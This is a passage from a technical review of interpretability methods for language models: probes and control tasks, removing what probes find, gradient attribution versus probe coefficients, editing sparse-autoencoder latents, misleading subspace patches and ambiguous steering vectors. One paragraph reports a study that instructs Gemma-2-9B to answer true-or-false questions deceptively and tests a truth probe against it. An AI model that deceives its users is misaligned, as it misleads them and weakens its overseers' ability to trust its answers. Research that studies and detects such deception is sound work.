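Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied the first possibility with probes that label each word's part of speech. For their control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels and kept that label wherever the word appeared. These labels contain no grammatical information, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

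On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it was about as accurate on parts of speech but could have got most of that score by memorizing. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but their selectivity, the gap between real and control accuracy, was lower on the first (26.0 and 31.4 points), perhaps because words are easier to identify from that layer.

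Other researchers then questioned what the control task measures. A random label depends only on the word, and activations usually identify the word, so high accuracy on the control task may come partly from the activations. This problem appeared in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), whose own probe scored 74% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with the length of the message needed to convey the labels to someone who already has the activations, which penalizes a probe that must memorize a lot.

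Researchers still use control tasks and now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well only by recognizing an activation's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

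In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) asked how much of a probe's accuracy is caused by what the language model learned in training. They trained a model on programs that move a robot around a grid, showing it only the states before and after each program. They then trained probes to predict the states in between from the model's activations. Because a probe might extract the program's text from the activations and compute the robot's moves itself, they trained a second probe on the same activations, with labels from a world in which the commands for moving and turning have swapped meanings. A probe that computes the moves entirely by itself should predict these labels just as accurately, so any higher accuracy on the real labels comes from the language model.

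Accuracy alone gave the wrong ranking here. For states after 6 to 10 steps, which the training data had shown as final states, the largest probe scored about 51%, 15 points higher than with the swapped labels. For states after fewer or more steps, it scored about 58%, but this was only 7 points higher than with the swapped labels. The method requires an alternative world that is no harder for the probe, and Jin and Rinard point out that such a world is hard to imagine for parts of speech, since "dog" would have to be an adverb.

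Jin and Rinard ask about an intervention on the training data. A positive answer means that training on those data put the information into the activations, but it doesn't show that the later layers use it.

### Removing what a probe finds

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by removing it from the activations and measuring how well the model still worked. They fitted a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it relied on, fitted a new probe to what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label. They did this at the last layer of BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. Only the word-prediction step comes after that layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

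In the version of the test where BERT could see the word it was predicting, it predicted about 94% of the words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
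| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes detect phrase boundaries easily, but removing that information does no damage. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal.

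The result for grammatical relations is less clear than the drop to 7.1% suggests. Removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations leaves very little, and removing as many random directions was nearly as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its final step. This restored accuracy to at least 92% for the other properties but to only 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal had taken other information too.

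Phrase boundaries may also matter under other conditions. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as in its training, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3 and 0.4. BERT could also have used the boundaries in earlier layers. But according to *Amnesic Probing*, Ravichander and colleagues had already found in 2020 that models encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require.

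### Weights and patterns

A probe's weights also don't reliably show which parts of an activation encode a concept. Haufe and colleagues explained why in a 2014 paper on brain recordings, which Guo and colleagues build on. Suppose an activation has two entries, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is the strength of a concept and n is unrelated noise. The best probe for s has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the noise. The second entry's weight is equal in magnitude to the first's, even though the second entry contains no information about the concept.

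Unlike the weights, the probe's *pattern* measures how much each entry changes, on average, when the probe's score rises by 1. Here the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the concept in the first entry. Steering along the weights would also push the noise down, which doesn't happen when the concept gets stronger on natural prompts.

However, neither the weights nor the pattern shows whether the later layers read x₁, x₂, both or neither.

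### Two predictions for one edit

Guo and colleagues make the comparison exact by asking how much a specified edit Δ(H) should change the output. Their target is the *intervention attribution*:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = E\big[\Delta(H)\cdot\nabla F(H)\big]$$

The gradient ∇F(H) gives the rate at which the output changes with each entry of the activation. Its dot product with the edit is the change we would see if F were linear along the edit, and α is the average of this dot product over prompts. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass per prompt, and the same gradient can be reused for any number of edits.

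A researcher with only recorded data could instead use a probe. She regresses the output Y on a latent's score S, which gives the slope β = cov(S, Y)/var(S), and multiplies this by how much the edit changes the score on average. Guo and colleagues call the result the *probe-implied change*:

$$\rho(\Delta) = \beta \times E[\text{change in } S]$$

Many ways of ranking latents contain the same information as the slope β. A correlation and the difference in a latent's average between two classes of output are both rescaled versions of β.

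The two predictions can disagree completely. Suppose both entries of the activation always equal the same number X, so H = (X, X), and the output is the second entry, F = x₂. A probe on the first entry fits perfectly with a slope of 1. Steering by adding 1 to the first entry raises the probe's score by 1, so ρ = 1. But the gradient of F is (0, 1) and the edit is (1, 0), so α = 0. The edit doesn't change the output because the later layers don't use the first entry.

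### Why no statistic of the recorded data can fix the effect

A better statistic than the regression slope wouldn't help. By Guo and colleagues' theorem in the first section, recorded activations and outputs can be consistent with any effect of an edit. The proof adds to F a linear function that is zero on all the data.

1. Take any recorded activation x₁ and all the differences between recorded activations. Suppose that the average edit is not a combination of these differences. Then part of it, z, is perpendicular to all of them.
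2. For any number t, define a new output function

$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\,z\cdot(x - x_1)$$

3. For every recorded x, the difference x − x₁ is perpendicular to z, so the added term is zero. F and F_t therefore produce exactly the same data, and every correlation, rank test and probe coefficient is the same for both.
4. The gradient of F_t is ∇F + tz, so the attribution changes from α to α + t|z|². Since t can be any number, so can the attribution.

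With H = (X, X), activations differ from one another only along (1, 1). The edit (1, 0) is the sum of a part along that line, (0.5, 0.5), and a part perpendicular to it, z = (0.5, −0.5). Setting t = 2 turns F = x₂ into F = x₁. The recorded data stay the same, but now α = 1 and the probe is right, so we can't tell from the data which of the two networks we have. The deconfounder has a similar problem when the causes pinpoint the factor, because there are then no cases in which the causes stay the same and the factor differs.

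The proof assumes that we can't rule out the added linear function in advance. Assuming that F is smooth doesn't rule it out, because a linear function has no curvature. A limit on how steep F can be would restrict t to a finite range, but we would have to justify that limit without looking inside the network.

Keeping an edit within the observed differences between activations isn't enough to determine its effect either. For example, suppose an activation has a single entry x, which is −1 or 1 on every prompt, and the output always equals x. If F is the function that maps the activation to the output, both F(x) = x and F(x) = x³ fit these observations. Adding a small amount to x is an edit along the observed difference, but it changes the output about three times as much if F(x) = x³.

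### Three sources of disagreement

If the researcher can compute gradients, she can also find out why a probe's prediction was wrong. Guo and colleagues split the gap between ρ and α into three parts. Write ū for the average edit and ḡ for the average gradient. Let p be the change in the whole activation that usually accompanies a change of that size in the probe's score, which is Haufe and colleagues' pattern multiplied by the average change in the score. Then

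$$\rho-\alpha=\underbrace{(\rho-p\cdot\bar g)}_{\text{curvature}}+\underbrace{(p\cdot\bar g-\bar u\cdot\bar g)}_{\text{omitted variables}}+\underbrace{(\bar u\cdot\bar g-\alpha)}_{\text{varying edits}}$$

The terms cancel in sequence, so the equation always holds, and each part has its own meaning.

- **Curvature.** The probe fits a line through outputs on different prompts, and the slope of that line can differ from the slope of F at each prompt. This part is zero if F is linear. It is also zero if the activations are Gaussian and vary in every direction, which SAE latents make unlikely because they are zero most of the time.
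- **Omitted variables.** On natural prompts, other parts of the activation move along with the score. The probe credits their effects to the score, but the edit leaves them alone.
- **Varying edits.** An ablation makes a larger change on prompts where the latent is more active. If the output is also more sensitive on those prompts, multiplying the average edit by the average gradient gives the wrong answer. Steering makes the same edit everywhere, so for steering this part is zero.

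Guo and colleagues give an example of each. The last column below adds what the full edit does.

| Source of the gap | Activations | Output | Edit | ρ | α | Actual average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature | −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variables | (X, X) | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Varying edits | 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

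In the last row, the probe predicts the actual effect exactly, and the attribution is twice the actual effect. At x = 2 the slope is 1, so the straight-line estimate of the effect of lowering x to 0 is −2. But the curve flattens on the way, and the output falls by only 1. The other half of the prompts don't change, so the average effect is −0.5. α is therefore correct for small edits, but whether it is better than ρ for the edits researchers actually make depends on the network.

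### Tests on four language models

Guo and colleagues therefore compared both predictions with real interventions in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one published SAE for each. Their eleven tasks included naming a country's capital or language, giving antonyms, simple arithmetic, and identifying who received an object in a short story. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to compute gradients and make the edits.

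Prompts were compared only within groups that had the same task, answer and length. Without this restriction, a probe mostly learns to distinguish answers and lengths. Differences between these groups typically accounted for 63% to 82% of the coefficient of a probe fitted to a whole task.

The latents were selected using a measure of statistical importance that accounts for correlations among them. The table compares the attribution of steering along these latents with the probe coefficient, and shows how well each method predicted the effect of ablating one latent on one prompt. Errors are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

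| Model | Median size of attribution relative to probe coefficient | Correct sign for ablation: gradient | Correct sign: probe | Average error: gradient | Average error: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

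A probe coefficient was typically 20 to 35 times as large as the attribution. Noisy coefficients could produce such a gap, so Guo and colleagues simulated what they would have seen if the true coefficient equaled the attribution. The median ratio of attribution to coefficient would then have been between 7% and 23%, and it was above the observed ratio in all 20,000 simulations for every model. The evidence is weaker for single latents. Guo and colleagues could rule out a zero gap for 227 of 756 combinations of latent and task, and the Llama figures rest on only 23 combinations.

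The probe gets the sign of an ablation's effect right less than half the time because it reads the activation only at the last position of the prompt, where many latents never fire. In a prompt about Turkey, a latent might fire only on the country's name. The probe then predicts that ablating the latent will change nothing, and Guo and colleagues count that as a wrong sign whenever the real effect isn't zero. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the probe usually predicts the opposite of what happens.

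Averaging the score over all positions mostly fixes this problem. The share of combinations in which the probe does not register the edit falls from between 9% and 53%, depending on the model, to 2% or less. The averaged probes still overstate the attribution, typically by a factor of 3 to 18, and in the two Gemma models their estimates have the opposite sign about half the time.

The "Turkish" example from the first section shows the gradient's advantage on one prompt. The gradient predicted that ablating the top-ranked latent would raise the answer's log-probability by 0.012 standard deviations, and it rose by 0.015. For the 23rd-ranked latent, the predicted rise was 0.224 and the actual rise was 0.201. On a similar prompt about Lebanon, ablating the top-ranked latent left the probability of "Arabic" at 0.448, while ablating the other latent raised it to 0.462.

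### Where the gradient stops working

For very small steering edits, the attribution matched the measured effect almost perfectly. These edits typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and a derivative should predict such a small change, so the match mainly confirms that the calculation is correct.

Guo and colleagues next ran a harder test with larger edits, steering by as much as each latent's highest activation on the held-out prompts. The attribution still had the right sign at least 93% of the time, but for 4% to 24% of the selected combinations, depending on the model, its error was more than half the attribution's size. At five times that steering distance, the error was this large for 65% to 74% of the combinations.

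Steering also begins to change answers often at these distances. The model's top choice for the first word of the answer changed in 5% to 22% of cases at the smaller distance and 30% to 68% at the larger. So the gradient is least reliable for the edits that matter most in practice. Even there, the attribution was closer than the probe to the measured effect for at least 95% of combinations.

The attribution also becomes less useful for choosing among latents. Guo and colleagues checked which method ranked the latent with the largest steering response first in the 28 combinations of model and task that had at least two selected latents.

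| Steering distance | Attribution | Importance measure | Probe coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation of the score | 28 of 28 | 4 | 2 |
| The latent's highest activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Five times the highest activation | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Choosing at random would succeed about 3 times. A gradient can therefore narrow the list of latents, but supporting a claim about a large edit requires making that edit.

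### Latents that respond to inputs and latents that move outputs

An SAE latent can be easy to interpret from the texts that activate it and still be useless for steering. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish *input features*, which mainly respond to patterns in the text, from *output features*, which mainly change what the model writes next. (Their features are SAE latents.)

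A latent's input and output scores both use a list of the 20 tokens that its direction would promote most if it went straight to the model's output step. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how likely the listed tokens become when the model reads "In my experience," with the latent amplified.

One latent in Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Strong steering along it makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another latent has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering along it produces a fairly natural sentence about a girl's hair. Few of the 6,800 latents from two Gemma models scored high on both. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers, and high output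 scores were common in the last third.

Most latents in the middle layers scored low on both measures. They may affect the output through later computations rather than by promoting particular words, and the output score would not capture that effect. For example, a latent that makes a model more cautious without favoring any one word could cause refusals and still have a low output score.

Arad and colleagues report that dropping latents with low output scores makes SAE steering two to three times as effective on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. They compare their results with the SAE scores in the original AxBench paper, 0.191 and 0.140 for the two layers tested. When they repeated the test without any filtering, they got 0.293 and 0.387. The best filter raised these scores to 0.546 and 0.470, so filtering itself improved steering by 86% and 21%. Prompting the model scored 1.07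 on both layers.

### Using gradients to select latents

The output score requires a separate run for each latent. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to score all the latents at once, multiplying each latent's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it and averaging over the tokens of a prompt. Apart from the sign and the averaging, this is the attribution estimate of the effect of ablating the latent on that prompt. A latent gets a high score only if it is active and the output is sensitive to it.

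They tested the method on questions about short passages, using only questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly. Setting the ten highest-scoring latents to zero reduced exact answers from 100% to 51%. When they chose the ten latents by activation alone, 92% of the answers stayed correct. They also tried replacing the top ten latents with the top ten from another question about the same passage, to make the model answer that question instead. The model gave the other question's exact answer 8% of the time with gradient selection and 5% with activation alone. Finding latents that an answer depends on is evidently easier than finding ones that can produce a different answer.

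*Decodability is Not Causality* applies the same idea to a truth probe, using Gemma-2-9B instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. It ranks SAE latents by how closely their directions match the probe's weights, and separately by the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 latents appear in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but 88 of the probe's top 100 latents are not in the gradient's top 100.

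They then ablated equal numbers of latents from different groups. Ablating latents high in both rankings changed the model's answer on 13% to 27% of the statements, depending on how many they removed. Ablating latents high only in the probe's ranking changed it on 6%, and ablating random ones changed it on 1%. The probe-only latents had more effect on the probe's score. When the researchers ranked latents on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the difference in changed answers was smaller, with 12% changing for latents high in both rankings and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

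Latents can also be chosen by their contribution to the probe's score, which depends on how active each latent is as well as on its direction. Ablating latents chosen this way changed 17.6% of the answers, nearly three times as many as ablating the latents that best matched the probe's weights. This method didn't use the model's gradient, so part of the problem was relying on the probe's weights alone.

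### What discovery scores are still good for

Guo and colleagues still recommend scores based on recorded data for finding candidate latents, and one of their results supports this. For each task, they used several methods to choose sets of up to ten latents, then ablated each set as a group on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by a measure of statistical importance in 23 of the 28, but the average advantage was within the range that different tasks could produce by chance, and in Gemma-2-2B the sets chosen by importance had larger effects on average. A good statistical screen can therefore find influential latents, even though its scores don't give the size or direction of their effects. The latent with the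 largest effect isn't always the best one to edit, because the best choice depends on what the researcher wants to change.

Guo and colleagues suggest that researchers making a causal claim about a selected latent report the attribution of the specific edit on held-out prompts (with an interval), the three parts of the gap, and how much of the edit lies outside the observed differences between activations.

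Scores based on recorded data are also enough for monitoring, because monitoring needs no causal claim. However, an SAE may add little to an ordinary probe for this purpose. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE latents as probe inputs when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels were noisy, or the test texts differed from the training texts. The latents sometimes helped on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods didn't consistently improve the results.

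## What it means to set a latent to a value

Guo and colleagues define every effect for a specified edit, but claims about latents are often less precise. For example, a researcher might report that "setting the latent to 3" makes a model refuse. Many different activations give the latent that value, so the researcher hasn't specified the edit.

The activation (2, 1, 3) has a score of 2 along v₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). Raising either its first entry to 3.67 or its second entry to 2.25 brings the score to 3. If the later layers use only the first entry, only the first edit changes the output.

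### An example from medicine

Spirtes and Scheines explain this problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* with an invented example about cholesterol. In the example, HDL cholesterol prevents heart disease and LDL cholesterol causes it. Total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of the two is high.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
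| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

A treatment that sets everyone's total cholesterol to medium could leave them with a 10% or an 80% risk of heart disease, depending on which kind of cholesterol it raises. The risk in the whole population is 48%, so setting the total to medium could help or harm. Observational data don't settle the matter. Among people whose total is already medium, 61% have heart disease, which matches the risk under neither treatment.

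A randomized trial would also be misleading. It would give one number for the drug tested, and the results wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on the heart. Spirtes and Scheines think that, without further knowledge, the most informative answer is the whole range of possible effects.

In a second version of the example, the risk of heart disease depends only on the total and is 30% whenever the total is medium. The effect of setting the total to medium on heart disease is then *determinate*, because every way of doing it gives the same risk. But if HDL also causes some other disease, the effect on that disease still depends on how the treatment changes the total.

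The sufficiency condition for factor models also applies to networks. If the output depends on the activations only through the latents, then setting one latent and holding the others fixed has a determinate effect. Otherwise, the effect can also depend on what else the edit changes in the activations. A researcher with access to the network can at least record the whole activation before and after the edit, whereas the doctors in the cholesterol example may not know that there are two kinds.

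### Three ways to set an SAE latent

The toy SAE from the first section rebuilds (2, 1, 3) with f₁ = 2, f₂ = 3 and an error term of (0.3, −0.1, 0). Suppose the output is x₁ + x₃, which is 5 here, and a researcher wants to set f₁ to 3.

| Method | New activation | SAE error term | f₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add v₁ | (2.6, 1.8, 3) | Kept | 3 | 5.6 |
| Encode, set f₁ to 3, decode | (2.3, 1.9, 3) | Dropped | 3 | 5.3 |
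| Swap in another prompt's activation with f₁ = 3 | (2.2, 2.1, 5) | Replaced | 5 | 7.2 |

The second method changes two things at once. It raises f₁, which adds 0.6 to the output, and drops the error term, which subtracts 0.3. The effect of raising f₁ can be isolated in two ways. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds the error term back after decoding. For an SAE that decodes by summing directions, this is the same edit as adding v₁. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) compares two reconstructions that differ in one latent, so the error term is missing from both. In the toy case, the output is 4.7 for the unedited reconstruction and 5.3 for the edited one, so the difference is again 0.6. In a real network, the two approaches can give different answers because the effect of an edit depends on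 the activation it starts from, and the second approach starts from a reconstruction rather than an activation the model computed.

The third method gives the model an activation that it produces on some prompt. But the swap also changes f₂ and the error term, and most of the rise in the output comes from f₂. This brings back the confounding that editing was supposed to remove.

Even adding v₁ may change other latents. Suppose the SAE has a third latent along (1, 0, 0) with the value max(0, x₁ − 2.2). This latent is zero on the original activation, but running the SAE again on the edited activation, (2.6, 1.8, 3), gives it a value of 0.4. The error term is then (−0.1, −0.1, 0) instead of (0.3, −0.1, 0). So "we changed only latent 1" is true of the sum that produced the edit, but may not be true of the latents the SAE computes from the edited activation.

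### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Researchers can also patch only the score along one direction, taking its value from another prompt and leaving everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how this method can mislead, even though it seems to avoid the faults of the others by using a value that occurs naturally and changing nothing else in the activation.

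In a simple example, an activation has two entries. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent. The second is 0 on every natural prompt. The later layers use only the second entry, so the output on these prompts is 0 whether or not the concept is present.

Suppose a researcher patches along (1, 1)/√2 from a prompt with the concept into a prompt without it. The prompts' scores along this direction are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 times the direction, which is (1, 1). The activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output rises from 0 to 1. The researcher might conclude that the model represents the concept along this direction and uses it to compute the output.

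Yet patching either entry alone has no effect, because the later layers don't use the first entry and the second is 0 on both prompts. Replacing the entire activation has no effect either. The diagonal patch works only because the first entry differs between the prompts and the direction carries that difference into the second entry. Makelov and colleagues call the first entry *causally disconnected* and the second *dormant*.

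They looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. If Mary and John go to a store and John hands some milk to someone, the model fills in "Mary" as the recipient. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which of the two positions holds the repeated name, and heads in later layers use that signal to copy the other name. The layer-8 MLP, a block of neurons between these heads, seemed to contribute almost nothing.

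Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to learn a direction along which patching makes the model behave as if the names were swapped. They ran it on the MLP's neurons and on the residual stream, the activation that passes from one layer to the next. The MLP turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation can't affect anything later. For the residual stream, they counted a direction as usable if the three main name-copying heads respond to it.

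The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name on sentences with new names and templates. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that it reverses.

| Patch | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Usable part of the direction only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Remaining part only | 0% | 13.9% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

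In the residual stream, the learned direction, its usable part and the entire activation all have similar effects. In the MLP, removing the part of the direction that has no effect of its own eliminates most of the direction's effect, as in the example with two entries.

The MLP's training doesn't seem to matter much. When Makelov and colleagues replaced its weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. They expect such directions in any MLP that sits between two components that pass a feature through the residual stream. They found the same pattern in a larger GPT-2 model when they patched it to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They also showed that such a patch is roughly equivalent to a popular way of editing facts in a model's weights. This may explain Hase and colleagues' earlier observation that fact editing works even in layers that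 don't appear to store the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, object that the test of removing the unusable part can reject a direction that everyone accepts. Their example, also from the original paper, is a small network that maps an input x to the activation (x, 0, x) and then computes 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third entry clearly carries the signal, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of an unusable part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and a usable part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch from x = 5 into x = 1, the full direction raises the output to 5, while the usable part raises it only to 1.8, a fifth of the intended change.

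This result depends on not rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has length 0.45. Makelov and colleagues patch along directions of length one. With that rescaling, the patch turns (1, 0, 1) into (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so the usable part keeps the whole effect. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. The network isn't a good test for either side because its output is a single weighted sum. After rescaling, every direction that affects the output has the same usable part, including the one that Makelov and colleagues call illusory.

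Wu and colleagues also make a more general argument that doesn't depend on that calculation. Natural activations vary in many ways that later layers don't use, so a direction that tracks a concept will usually include some of this unused variation, which alone is no reason to reject the direction. They regard the MLP results as facts about activation geometry that a good method should be able to find.

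Wu and colleagues also doubt that the search found anything in the MLP. Patching along the learned direction made the model output the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, whereas their own studies routinely reach rates such as 85%. They warn that a percentage reduction in preference can be large when behavior hardly changes. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved. But GPT-2 starts with a much stronger preference, with average odds of about 33 to 1. Reducing the log odds by 47% leaves odds of about 6 to 1, which is a real change even though the answer stays the same. Their criticism of the fact experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may have been fitted only to produce that answer.

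The two groups agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and changed the model's answer about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. The groups disagree about what to call an effect that natural prompts never produce. In the example with two entries, we can describe the activation by its scores along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both scores track the concept, and the output is proportional to their difference, which is always zero on natural prompts. On this description, the MLP has two channels for the concept, which cancel each other, and the patch changes one of them.

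Makelov and colleagues concede that their experiments can't rule this out and that nobody has a settled definition of the true mechanism. They find it unlikely because it would require exact cancellation in layer after layer, and because random weights produce the same result. These are good reasons, but they depend on how networks are likely to work, which a patch can't measure. Both descriptions still support the narrower conclusion that patching along the MLP direction changes the output, but that on natural prompts the concept doesn't reach the output through that MLP to any important extent. They advise searching in the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch, and checking a direction by means other than its effect on the output.

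### Activations that no prompt produces

The patched activation (0, 1) never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that this is normal for patching. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disk of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk because it is 1.41 from the origin. They prove that repeatedly swapping entries between natural activations will eventually produce an activation outside the natural region, unless that region is a box aligned with the entries.

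They then measured the distance between natural and edited activations for three common methods: patching along the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and a version of distributed alignment search. In each case the edited activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other.

Moving activations outside their natural distribution can be harmless. If the later layers don't use a direction, moving along it doesn't change what they compute, and if they use only the sign of a score, a score of 1 has the same effect as a score of 5. Whether the move is harmless also depends on the claim. A change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter an intermediate layer, which would undermine a claim about that layer.

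Grant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. An edit can activate a pathway that natural prompts don't use and still produce the behavior the researcher predicted, as in the MLP. It can also change the model's behavior in situations the researcher doesn't test, so the researcher can miss a side effect even when the experiment succeeds.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues change the search for a direction so that it penalizes edited activations for diverging from natural ones. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence without lowering the share of edits that had the intended effect. A second version penalizes divergence only along the dimensions that matter for the behavior. In small synthetic tasks, this made the edits work better on cases unlike the training data. They present both versions as first steps and note that divergence doesn't by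 itself invalidate a method.

No correction of this kind can fully solve the problem, because staying close to natural activations can conflict with isolating a latent. If two entries are equal on every natural prompt, no edit that stays natural can change only one of them, which is the positivity problem again. The researcher can make the unnatural edit and measure its effect, but she then has to decide whether that effect is relevant to her question. It is relevant for an engineer who plans to steer a deployed model, because the deployed model will receive the same unnatural activations, but it may not be relevant to a claim about why the model refused a particular request.

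### Interchangeable steering vectors

Directions that later layers don't use also make steering vectors ambiguous. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + 4x₂ + x₃. Adding v₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) raises the output by 5, and adding (0.8, −0.6, 0) doesn't change it. The sum of these two vectors, (1.4, 0.2, 0), therefore also raises the output by 5, although it points 45 degrees away from v₁.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, apply this argument to language models. A small edit v to an activation changes the model's logits (its raw scores for every possible next token) by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of the logits' derivatives with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves its effect unchanged to first order. We then can't tell from the model's behavior which of these vectors represents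 the concept, though we can still measure the effect of each one by adding it to the activation.

They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. For each trait, they computed a steering vector as the average difference in activations between 50 pairs of contrasting prompts, then added random directions perpendicular to it. Classifiers scored the resulting texts for the trait. With ten random directions per trait, the scores typically differed by 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. Steering vectors from a second method, which uses the direction of greatest variance, gave similar scores, even though one pair of vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54. However, this experiment compared the two vectors only with each other, so the scores would also be similar if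 neither vector had affected them.

The proof requires a direction that has no effect on later layers on any prompt. The vocabulary is much larger than the activation, so J has far more rows than columns, and nothing guarantees that such a direction exists in a real model. Makelov and colleagues looked for one in GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8 and found that every direction affected at least one later component. The ambiguity may therefore be only approximate in the residual stream, where researchers usually steer.

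Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the number of ignored directions from how activations vary over 200 prompts. In Llama, activations vary appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But this variation doesn't show which directions the later layers use. In the example with two entries, the output depends only on the second entry, which never varies, even though the first does. They acknowledge that they haven't verified that the directions with little variation are the ones the later layers ignore.

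Their own logit measurements suggest that they don't. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as the steering vector had. Replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits further, as Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize. But a replacement removes one vector and adds another, so it moves the activation about 1.41 times as far as adding one does. If the logits moved in proportion to the activation, the shift from adding a vector would be 0.71 times the shift from replacing one. It was 0.67 to 0.73 times for Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 times for Llama.

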